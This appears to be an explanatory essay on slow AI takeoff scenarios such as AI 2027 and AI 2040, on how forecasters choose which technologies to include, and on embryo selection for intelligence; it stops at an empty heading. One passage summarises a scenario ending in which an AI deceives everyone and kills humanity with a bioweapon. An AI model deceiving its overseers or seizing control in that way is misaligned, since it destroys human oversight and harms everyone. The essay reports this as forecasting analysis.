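# Human enhancement, robots, lie detectors and military power in scenarios of a slow AI takeoff

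## What is a slow AI takeoff, and why would other technologies matter in it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as human experts to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A fast takeoff might last a few months, while a slow one would last years or decades, either because progress is hard or because governments hold it back. Forecasters often describe takeoffs in scenario forecasts, which are detailed, dated stories of how the future might go that they write to test whether the parts fit together.

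Most of the detail in these scenarios concerns AI itself, the companies that build it and the governments that try to control it. But a takeoff that lasts a decade leaves time for other inventions to arrive before superintelligence. Genetic engineering or brain implants might make people smarter, and robots might become numerous enough to do most physical work. A reliable lie detector might let rival states check each other's promises. New weapons might let one state overpower the rest. Any of these could change who controls superintelligence and how carefully they build it. Whether an invention arrives in time depends on how long the takeoff lasts, and writers have used "slow" in at least three senses.

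### Three meanings of "slow"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He was concerned with how much time people would have to respond. Governments could debate, pass laws and train specialists during a takeoff that lasted decades, but they could do almost nothing in one that lasted days.

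In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an economic definition: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. "Slow" is a little misleading, because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. It now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Christiano was interested in the order of events. In a slow takeoff, moderately powerful AI would transform the economy for some years before very powerful AI arrived, so the world would already be very different when superintelligence appeared.

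The remaining kind of slowness comes from policy. Governments may forbid going from expert-level AI to superintelligence in a year, even if it is technically possible. In Axios' *First look* at the 2026 scenario AI 2040: Plan A, scenario co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

Forecasters also measure takeoff from different starting points, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), measured from when AI could do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do all of them. He thought the result depended heavily on how much computing power it would take to train such an AI. Under one of his lower assumptions, he gave a 40 percent chance that this takeoff would take less than a year and a 90 percent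 chance that it would take less than ten. He expected superintelligence less than a year after that, unless humanity chose to go slower. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2040, used a later starting point in its earlier *Takeoff Forecast*, beginning with an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. A takeoff that takes one year by that measure could take several years by Davidson's.

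For other technologies, the important period starts when AI can greatly speed up research in their fields and ends when superintelligence arrives. A takeoff slowed by policy favours these technologies most, because researchers have very capable AI and years to use it. If progress is slow by nature, researchers may have just as many years, but weaker AI help for most of that time.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

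Two scenarios by the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, illustrate a fast and a slow takeoff. In AI 2027, published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027. Its AI systems then take over AI research and make it about 4 times faster than human researchers alone could, then 25 times, then 250 times. Superintelligence exists by the end of the year. In one of the scenario's two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing against China, and its AI deceives everyone, waits until there are enough robots and kills humanity with a bioweapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down long enough to make its AI obey, and a small committee ends up with power over the world.

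In AI 2027, robots and new weapons appear after the large jump in AI capability and as a result of it. The jump takes a year, which is too short for anything else to affect it.

The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, describes a future the group recommends, whereas *AI 2027* described one it feared. According to its announcement, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write both scenarios, outlines the plot in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, an unusually wise American president concludes that no country can slow down alone and proposes a joint regime to China. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Neither side trusts the other, so the deal relies on controlling AI chips, which are hard to make and hide. The two governments take joint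 control of the supply of new chips, trace an estimated 98.5 percent of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that auditors from both sides can inspect.

In AI 2040, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate from the early 2030s, then stop in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Millions and later billions of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on how to make a superintelligence that shares human aims. They also do most white-collar work, cure diseases and raise economic growth to double and then triple digits. The climb to superintelligence begins only in 2040, when people are confident that the AIs are trustworthy. This takeoff is slow in calendar time, though it would feel fast to the people living through it. Triple-digit growth means that output doubles within a year, so the scenario counts as slow under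 Christiano's test only if output has already doubled over some earlier four-year period.

That combination makes the missing technologies stand out, and readers of AI 2040 soon asked about them. If a vast workforce of genius-level AIs has years to cure cancer, it also has years to work on brains, weapons and lie detectors.

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait longer for still more inventions, and the tightest of them limit the window to a decade or two. Treaties break down over time. The START and New START arms control agreements held for a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A state that had hidden the untraced 1.5 percent of chips might build a dangerous AI of its own after somewhat more than a decade. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a job that needs a city-sized data centre may eventually run on equipment a university could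 own, and inspectors could not find every such machine. Alexander expects that problem to become pressing within a few decades. Alexander also gives a reason that the scenario's main text leaves out. As years of safety work reduce the danger from AI, the accumulated danger from nuclear war and engineered pandemics grows, and at some point further delay adds more risk than it removes. Alexander thinks this allows a slightly longer wait than the other reasons do, though still decades rather than centuries.

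These arguments are about human misbehavior, and people who fear AI more than they fear broken treaties will weigh them differently. Larsen's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (2026) lists a rival called Plan S, which would halt all frontier AI progress for at least a few years and perhaps indefinitely. Some versions tie the restart to another technology, with progress resuming when, for example, lie detectors work or people have become more intelligent. The length of the pause then depends on how soon that technology arrives, and the treaty has to last until it does.

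### Why lead times decide what can matter

A rough sum shows which inventions could arrive within a given window. Take the years of research that an invention would need without AI, divide them by the factor by which AI speeds research up, and add the years of physical process that AI cannot shorten:

*lead time = (research time ÷ speed-up) + physical time*

Suppose that a genetic method of raising children's intelligence needs fifteen more years of research, then five years of trials, then twenty years for the children to grow up. A new drone needs five years of research and design, then half a year of building and testing. These figures are illustrative and are not forecasts. If research and design go ten times faster, the drone takes 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 year, while the genetic method takes 1.5 + 5 + 20 = 26.5 years, far too long for a ten-year window.

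| Illustration | No AI help | Research 2× faster | Research 10× faster | Instant research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement from birth (15 years' research, 25 physical) | 40 years | 32.5 years | 26.5 years | 25 years |
| New drone (5 years' research, 0.5 physical) | 5.5 years | 3 years | 1 year | 0.5 years |

Better AI hardly helps the first row. Even if research took no time, the first enhanced adults would be 25 years away, because trials and childhood can't be shortened. For an invention of this kind, when somebody starts matters more than how good the AI is. The drone fits into a ten-year window even without AI's help, and with strong help it could fit into AI 2027's single year. Robots fall in between, because machines have to build the next machines.

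The sum is crude. It is too optimistic where research consists largely of waiting for experiments. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* report that the technology writer Kevin Kelly made this objection to fast takeoffs in general. He thinks faster thought would do little for progress, because slower processes would soon hold it back. The sum can also be too pessimistic, because physical time is less fixed than it suggests. Doctors could skip the twenty years of growing up by treating adults, if anyone finds a treatment that works on them, and a frightened government could shorten trials. An invention can also influence events before it exists, as it would under a Plan S in which two governments agree to wait for it.

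### How likely a slow takeoff looks in late 2026

Recent evidence points towards a faster takeoff. The most important evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining the records of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's staff studied performance data on released and unreleased models, computing budgets, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly fifteen people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that extra training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

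The doubling is a central estimate, and the uncertainty is wide. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. Outsiders also have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks too. Even so, the finding surprised people who follow the matter closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of AI 2040, for example, had expected a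 speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, works out what a doubling implies in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra explains that a model's capability is roughly the product of its training computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before for overall capability to advance at double speed. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, labour must grow by the square of the gain, a factor of about four to nine. Because easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster, Cotra estimates a tenfold boost to labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold.

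The same arithmetic lengthens the times in the table if experiments also count for half in biology or drone design and the number of laboratories and test ranges stays the same. Researchers who work ten times faster would then get results only about three times faster, and a tenfold speed-up of research would take a hundredfold gain in labour. The drone would need about two years instead of the one year in the table, and the enhanced adults would need nearly thirty. Billions of artificial geniuses might supply the hundredfold gain in AI 2040, but METR measured nothing close to it.

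For AI itself, Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That estimate rests on one company over one year, and OpenAI's reports give some grounds for expecting a rougher path. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress below what its activity figures suggest. Its November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), describes how uneven the agents remain. They finished 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without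 help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models to users. A research process with such gaps still depends on people at many points.

A naturally slow takeoff now looks unlikely, though the low end of METR's range leaves it possible. Larsen would like economists to study "natural slow takeoff worlds" but does not expect to live in one. If takeoff does last a decade, the most likely reason is that governments slowed it down.

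Some of the people building AI want it to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower gains in capability and promised that progress "will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI systems build their own successors. But Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The step he welcomes on coordination with China is a hotline for reporting incidents, which falls far short of the joint control of the world's chips in Plan A.

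Governments that wanted a slower takeoff could slow it mainly by limiting the computing power available for AI research. Larsen reports the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in this computing power would make the intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. A one-year takeoff would then take six years. Assuming the same relation holds for deeper cuts, stretching one year to ten would require about a nineteenfold cut, or between thirteenfold and seventyfold across the interval. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is currently improving, a rate that METR has since tried to estimate at one company.

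More compute would also shorten a takeoff. In AI 2040, governments let the stock of chips grow while restraining what companies do with them, and Davidson objects that this piles up "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed after compute had grown tenfold, the same estimate implies that a takeoff that would have lasted a year would last about two months. Larsen takes the objection seriously enough to want a version of the plan that limits chips instead of algorithms. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent, which is also a fair first guess at the chance that the slower technologies would get a decade-long window.

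## How do scenario writers decide which technologies to include?

In July 2026, soon after AI 2040 came out, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario objected to its omissions and asked why so many forecasts ignore likely progress in fields other than AI. The commenter cited Merge Labs and Neuralink, two companies that develop brain–computer interfaces, which are devices that read from or write to the brain directly. If these devices raised people's intelligence by 3 to 4 standard deviations, the commenter thought, they would transform the world even without further progress in AI. One standard deviation equals 15 IQ points, so a boost of that size would raise an average person's IQ to between 145 and 160. About one person in 740 scores 145 or more today.

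One of the scenario's writers replied that they expected no such boost, and would probably have written a different scenario if they had. The commenter responded with a longer list, which included editing the genes of adult brains and copying a whole brain into software, and argued that with ten years and an AI that can automate science, some of this had a good chance of working before AI took off. The team agreed with the overall point. They said they had tried to think through a range of technologies, and pointed to military power, robots and lie detectors, but had no doubt missed important ones. They had hardly looked into brain–computer interfaces, which they said might deserve a bigger role earlier in the story.

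Scenario writers seldom explain why they leave things out, so this exchange and the rest of the thread are unusually informative. The team gave several reasons, some more convincing than others.

### Reasons for leaving a technology out

The reply about brain–computer interfaces depends on the size of the effect, since a writer can leave out a device that makes people only slightly cleverer with little effect on the scenario. But the size depends on which version of the technology the writer has in mind. Another commenter asked why Plan S, the long halt to frontier AI, did not include human intelligence enhancement. The writer of that part answered that enhancement mattered less than other people seemed to think. A few messages later, they discovered that the writer had pictured a tiny group of extremely gifted children, while the commenter had meant a shift of 3 standard deviations across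 most of the population. The writer conceded that this would be a much bigger change.

The writer objected that the bigger change would come too late. They argued that raising the whole world by 3 SD would be almost impossible within 30 years, because most parents would want to see the first enhanced children grow up before doing the same. A story that reaches superintelligence in 2040 can leave out something that cannot happen before the late 2050s, but this argument is weaker for Plan S, which might last for decades. A commenter, kman, had co-written an optimistic post about editing adults' genes and now considered it far too hopeful. Kman still thought that germline engineering, which means choosing or changing the genes of embryos, eggs or sperm, was quite likely to work within a couple of decades, and that a scenario as long as Plan S should mention it. If that estimate is even roughly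 right, kman is right about Plan S, though Plan A can still leave germline engineering out.

Writers also leave out what they do not know about. The AI Futures Project's members are mainly AI forecasters, and outside their own field they rely on other people or on guesses. For the politics in AI 2027, they asked congressional staff and people at Washington think tanks. Nobody knew who would win the 2028 election, so the team picked a candidate. They had to write something because an election must have a winner, but a writer who knows little about brain implants can leave them out, and readers may not notice.

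Even a well-informed team can include only inventions that somebody has already thought of. One commenter noticed that AI 2040 presents ideas familiar in today's AI safety research as discoveries made several years from now. The commenter found this slightly off, but accepted that nobody can describe a discovery before it happens. It is hard to see an alternative, so a scenario's future science will mostly consist of current research projects that have succeeded. This is another reason to expect surprises from technologies that appear in no scenario.

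Length also affects which technologies a scenario includes. AI 2027 is about 50 pages long and gives each period a page or two, as Kokotajlo told the legal and security publication Lawfare in August 2026. AI 2040 moves much of its reasoning into supplements. The alternatives to Plan A are much shorter, and the writer responsible for them said that they went into less detail and let the stories trail off. As a result, human enhancement got some of the least space in the plan that allows the most time for it.

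### What readers will tolerate

The same writer said they also avoided mentioning enhancement because it is "a topic that'll raise a lot of hackles", and they would want to bring it up only if they thought it important. Another commenter had guessed this reason, and suggested that the story would be much less approachable if an ordinary citizen got a cognitive upgrade in 2035.

Another awkward subject, besides enhancement, was how the scenario's governments decide in 2040 who gets which parts of space. An early draft of the main text covered this, but according to *Introducing Plan A*, the team took it out because they feared that policymakers in Washington would balk at auctions of galaxies. It still appears in an epilogue and a supplement. Somebody also warned Alexander against the term "universal basic income", so the payment that every citizen receives became a "citizen's dividend". Alexander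 and the team agreed not to list Alexander as a co-author, because Alexander had written less of this scenario than of AI 2027 and could discuss the plan more freely without being listed, with less risk of bad publicity.

The AI 2027 team had reason to consider readers who judge a whole scenario by its oddest part. AI 2027 reached millions of people, including the American vice president, JD Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. One such reader, Pethokoukis (2026), drew on a courtroom maxim in *Superintelligence soon*. The maxim lets jurors disregard everything said by a witness who has lied once, and he adapted it into "absurdum in uno, absurdum in omnibus". He argued that if a key premise is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd.

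This argument is logically weak, because a false premise undermines only the conclusions that depend on it. A treaty on chips could be a good idea even if the economic growth in the same story is fantasy. The argument is probably accurate, though, about how busy people read. Still, cutting the strange technologies did not win Pethokoukis over, because his doubts were about the economics. The team kept the triple-digit growth rates because the plan depends on them, although many readers find them at least as hard to accept as a brain implant.

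Kokotajlo told Axios that it is good to recommend what would actually be good, even to people who will probably not listen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised this remark in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo's view is compatible with leaving out some technologies to suit the audience, if the team saves its readers' patience for the claims that matter most. But unless a writer happens to answer a comment about an omission, readers can't tell whether a technology is missing because it is unlikely, slow, or embarrassing.

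### Why lie detectors got in

Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a list of the problems the team is trying to solve, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. The technologies in AI 2040 relate fairly directly to these problems. Military power bears on war, and robots bear on jobs and on who holds power. Robots are also hard to leave out because so much else in the story depends on them. One commenter pointed out that without robots, AI can affect the physical world only as fast as human hands can work, and the scenario's economic growth would stall.

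The inclusion of lie detectors is harder to explain. A commenter was baffled that AI 2040 spends many paragraphs on them in its chapter for 2037 when none of its other claims seemed to depend on them. The team replied that AI research would bring new ideologies and political divisions as well as cheaper houses and cars, and that a reliable human lie detector was one example of a social invention that could have large consequences. They thought such a device was about two-thirds likely to exist during the scenario's pause, and about 95 percent likely once there was superintelligence. They added that none of this had much bearing on whether Plan A was a good idea.

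Another answer in the same thread does not fit well with that. A commenter had asked about covert projects, meaning AI development that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement, and suspected that a long pause would use up America's whole lead. The writer replied that it would not, because by 2040 better technology, such as lie detectors and ways of checking AI hardware without exposing secrets, would make everyone very confident that no covert project existed. The writer thought that other methods would very likely expose a large covert project anyway, so the plan does not collapse without lie detectors, but they do contribute to that confidence. If there is a one-in-three chance that they never arrive, there is also some chance that the two governments reach 2040 less sure of each other than they are in the story.

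Writers can test how much a scenario depends on a technology by deleting it from the draft and seeing which later events still make sense. Deleting robots from AI 2040 would remove most of its economy, while deleting lie detectors would leave nearly everything in place, though with somewhat less trust.

### How the stories get written

Which technologies a scenario includes also depends on how its writers work. Kokotajlo described the making of AI 2027 to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). He and Eli Lifland worked alone for a couple of months before others joined, and about five people eventually worked on the project full time for more than half a year. They wrote one period at a time, starting at the end of 2024 and asking at each step what would most likely happen next. When they reached the wildest part of 2027, they stopped to play war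 games in which people took the parts of governments and companies. According to the scenario's website, there were about 25 such exercises. The team considered turning one of the games into the scenario but chose to write its own, using ideas from the games. More than 100 people then commented on the draft in the largest round of review.

The idea of including lie detectors came from one of these games. The players had very capable AIs, and somebody proposed using them to build a better polygraph. In the game, this soon changed both a treaty negotiation and a power struggle inside the American government. Kokotajlo calls it perhaps his favourite example of something the team had not been thinking about. He had a similar experience writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, a forecast he published in 2021. Going year by year made him ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings and how companies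 would respond, which he would otherwise never have considered.

The method is good at producing surprises of this kind, but it doesn't include checking a list of technologies. An invention gets in if a player or reviewer happens to think of it, so a game that included a geneticist might have produced different ones.

AI 2027 would have given other technologies little room however the team wrote it, because AI becomes so important in the story. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that everything else gets "steamrolled" and world history becomes the history of AI. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that companies plan to automate AI research before other work because that would let them go faster. If they succeed, AI research gets the first and largest benefit from AI's help, and fields such as medicine and neuroscience benefit later. This is a sound reason for a story about a one-year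 takeoff to concentrate on AI, but it does not apply to AI 2040.

Governments and think tanks tend to start from a list of factors instead. The British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) from six "critical uncertainties", which its staff judged to be both highly uncertain and among the most influential factors in the future of AI. They combined these in different ways and used research and expert judgement to develop the results into five contrasting stories. Even if each factor could turn out in only two ways, there would be 64 combinations, so choosing five takes a good deal of judgement. The stories end in 2030, too soon for enhancement from birth to matter.

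The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a related method called morphological analysis for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. Analysts list the factors that matter and the values each could take, discard contradictory combinations, and write stories about some of the rest. CFG's core scenarios differ on two main variables: whether automated research drives AI forward rapidly or progress levels off, and whether one dominant actor controls advanced AI or several compete. These variables allow only four combinations, so at least two of the five core scenarios must share one and differ in some other way. Each scenario is told year by year, much as in AI 2027, and has two endings.

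A list of variables makes omissions easy to see. Neither of CFG's variables is a technology other than AI, so a critic can easily argue that one should be added. To find what AI 2027 omits, a critic has to read the whole text and notice what never happens. But choosing the list at the start also prevents the kind of discovery that the polygraph game produced, because the analysts decide what matters before they have worked through any of the story.

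The methods are also less independent than they look. CFG held structured sessions with outside experts and sought informal feedback from existing projects, including AI 2027. Several scenarios treat the same technologies as important partly because their writers have been talking to each other.

### Stories built around another technology

Writers who start with a different technology end up describing a very different world. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson starts with emulations, which are working copies of human brains made by scanning them and simulating their cells on computers. He assumes that emulations arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by other means, then uses standard economics and social science to work out the wages, cities and customs of their society. The book says little about the kind of AI that companies are building now. Since it was published,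 AI has advanced rapidly and nobody has emulated a human brain, so the order Hanson assumed looks unlikely. But by focusing on one technology, he was able to explore consequences that a scenario covering many technologies would not have had room for.

Bostrom took another approach in *Superintelligence*, which surveys five paths to intelligence much greater than ours: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He expected AI or emulation to go furthest, and thought brain–computer interfaces looked unpromising. Biological enhancement has a place in the story even if it never leads to superintelligence directly, because it could produce people cleverer than anyone alive, who might then speed up work on the other paths. Robots and lie detectors are not on the list because neither makes anyone more intelligent.

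The table below sets out what each of these works puts at the centre and what it leaves at the edge.

| Work | At the centre | Other technologies with a part | Little or no part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Automated AI research | Robots and new weapons, after the jump in AI | Human enhancement before superintelligence |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Genius-level AI under joint control | Robots, military technology, lie detectors, tools for verifying the treaty, medicine | Human enhancement, including brain–computer interfaces |
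| AI 2040, Plan S | A halt to frontier AI | Few, as the account is short | Human enhancement |
| *The Age of Em* | Brain emulation | Robot bodies, faster computers | AI built without copying brains |
| *Superintelligence*, on paths | AI | Emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, networks | Technologies that do not raise intelligence |

Human enhancement appears on Bostrom's list but has almost no part in AI 2027 or Plan A, the AI Futures Project's two scenarios. Bostrom was writing when AI was far weaker, and he was asking what could produce or speed up superintelligence over an indefinite period. AI 2027 and Plan A follow dated timelines, which leave little time for enhancement because it is slow.

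### What an extra detail costs

The main argument for leaving technologies out comes from probability. A story is true only if all its parts are true, so every added claim makes it less likely. If a scenario has five independent steps and each is 80 percent likely, the chance that all five happen is

*0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33*

or about one in three. Kokotajlo accepts this. When Sun put the objection to him, he agreed that the chance of AI 2027 coming true in every particular was extremely small, and said that the team meant it as one path through a branching tree of possible futures.

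Writers can easily overlook that each added technology makes a scenario less likely, because detail makes a story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent and the first group's was 0.14 percent, though an invasion followed by a break in relations can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A vivid paragraph about brain implants might likewise make a slow takeoff scenario seem more likely.

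This multiplication understates a story's probability when its parts tend to occur together. A commenter worried that AI 2040 rests on several assumptions, including rapid progress in robotics. The team answered that robotics and automated AI research are correlated, so anyone who expects AI companies to automate their own research soon should also expect capable robots before long. Suppose the first of the five steps is 80 percent likely, and each of the others is 95 percent likely once the first has happened. The chance of all five is then 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 65 percent, twice the earlier figure. If the team is right about the link, which a commenter with factory experience doubted, adding robots to a story about powerful AI lowers its probability only slightly.

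Leaving out a technology can also make a scenario wrong. In a loose outline, the omission may only mean that the writer has no view. AI 2027 and AI 2040 are much more definite. They give dates, and figures for such things as employment change as the reader scrolls down the page. A figure for employment in 2036 depends on some assumption about whether people have brain implants, and if the text never mentions implants, the assumption is that they make no difference. Suppose a writer ignores four technologies, each with an independent 20 percent chance of changing the result. The chance that none of them does is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, so it is more likely than not that at least one of the writer's four unstated assumptions is wrong. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related complaint about the defensive technologies missing from AI 2027.

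A scenario is more likely to be right about a single technology if it includes that technology only when it is more likely than not to arrive. The team estimates that a version of AI 2040 with lie detectors is about twice as likely to be right on that point as a version without them. By the same rule, a technology with a 10 percent chance of arriving should stay out, even if it would change everything else in the story. But a few improbable things happen in most decades, so a writer who always chooses the most likely next step may end up with a story that has too few surprises.

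Kokotajlo's answer is to write more branches. AI 2027 has two endings, and AI 2040 adds several alternative plans and side stories. But writers still have to choose which branches are worth writing, because the number doubles with each technology that may or may not arrive. Five technologies would need 32 stories, and ten would need 1,024. There are also few people available to write them. The AI Futures Project held a contest for other people's scenarios after AI 2027 and received about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo says were of very low quality.

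A scenario's low overall probability matters less when its purpose is prescriptive. AI 2040, for example, shows what its authors recommend and assumes that the American government makes good choices. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the point of telling it step by step is what the team calls "scenario scrutiny", because many plans prove unworkable once someone works through them in detail. The exercise exposed at least one weakness in AI 2040, which is that almost nothing important happens until the deal with China. Kokotajlo now thinks it would be more realistic for serious domestic regulation to come first and make the deal easier. But this kind of scrutiny can only find problems that arise from what the scenario includes, so a plan may seem to work because the scenario leaves out an invention that would have made it fail.

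Leaving an invention out can also make a rival plan look worse than it is. The commenter who asked about enhancement in Plan S understood the team to prefer Plan A partly because they did not see what people would do with the extra time a longer halt would provide. The commenter replied that people would use it for enhancement. The team member doubted that this would help much, and elsewhere in the thread the team allowed that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. If the commenter is right about the benefits, Plan S looked worse partly because its decade included almost none of the inventions that filled Plan A's.

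## Could human intelligence be enhanced before superintelligence arrives?

The long pause in Plan S could be used to enhance human intelligence only if someone makes enhancement work. Readers of AI 2040 had four methods in mind: germline engineering, editing the genes of adults, brain–computer interfaces, and whole brain emulation. Companies already sell embryo selection, a weak form of germline engineering. The other methods might achieve more, but they are much further from working.

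### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and compute a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait. The parents then have the embryo with the highest score implanted. This doesn't alter any genes, so the couple might have had the same child anyway.

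The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is

*gain = i(n) × s × r*

Here i(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, s is the spread among siblings, and r is the predictor's accuracy within families, where 1 is perfect. The highest-scoring of ten embryos scores on average 1.54 standard deviations above its siblings' mean, but only a fraction r of that advantage appears in the trait.

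Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, calculate that polygenic scores have half as much variance among siblings as in the population. The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of the square root of two, from 15 IQ points to about 10.6, which can serve as s.

The accuracy r has to be estimated by comparing siblings. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, some early studies picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families or ethnic groups. A score built on those genes can distinguish rich families from poor ones and still be of little use for ranking a couple's embryos.

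Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom made an influential early estimate in a 2014 paper. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they simulated ten million couples with a spread of 7.5 points among siblings and found that the best of ten embryos would gain 11.5 points on average. That is 1.54 × 7.5, which assumes that a genetic score predicts the differences among siblings perfectly (r = 1). An r of 0.71 with the wider spread of 10.6 gives the same answer, so in practice a score would have to explain half of the variation in IQ (0.71 squared).

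Later estimates used existing genetic scores. Karavani and colleagues randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had also taken cognitive tests, and simulated embryos for each pair. Their score explained 4.3 percent of the variation in test results. Selecting the best of ten embryos gave a gain of about 3 points, and selecting the best of five, a typical yield from one round of IVF, gave about 2.5.

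Better scores would raise these figures up to a ceiling, but analysts disagree about how high it is. The sceptical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* relies on a large study of siblings and puts the ceiling for scores of this type at 14 percent of the variation. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the science of 2016–17, uses data from unrelated people and puts it at 33 percent or more, or at 44 percent if researchers gave better IQ tests. Any of these percentages can be used directly in the formula.

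| Source of the accuracy figure | Variation explained | r | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, existing score | 4.3% | 0.21 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| *Science fictions*, ceiling from siblings | 14% | 0.37 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, ceiling from unrelated people | 33% | 0.57 | 7.1 points | 9.4 points |
| Shulman and Bostrom, implied | 50% | 0.71 | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

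The values in the last column are within half a point of what each source reports for ten embryos (3, 6, 9 and 11.5). The sources use nearly the same model, and the large differences between their estimates come almost entirely from the different values they use for r.

The formula can also be used to check company claims. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* reports that Nucleus Genomics offers parents predictions of traits including intelligence. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* says the company's model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the best embryo and the average one, r would have to be 0.88, and the score would explain 77 percent of the variation in IQ, far above every ceiling in the table. If it is the gap between the best and the worst, r is 0.44, and parents who choose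 the best embryo gain about 7 points over choosing at random. That is much more believable, but still above the ceiling from the sibling study.

Real couples would gain less than the table suggests, because the top-ranked embryo may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled these losses for two groups of IVF patients and, using the best score available in 2016, estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points. Results for individual children would also vary widely. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents who use a score that explains 15 percent of the variation to choose among ten embryos. Their child's expected IQ is 106, but the 95 percent range runs from 88 to 125, and about a quarter of such children would score below 100.

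*Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports warnings from professional societies that the screening is not ready for clinical use. One reason, according to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, is that nobody has fully tested the scores in embryos. Parents can already buy the screening, but a gain of a few points for a small number of children would make little difference in a scenario about superintelligence.

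### Stronger germline methods

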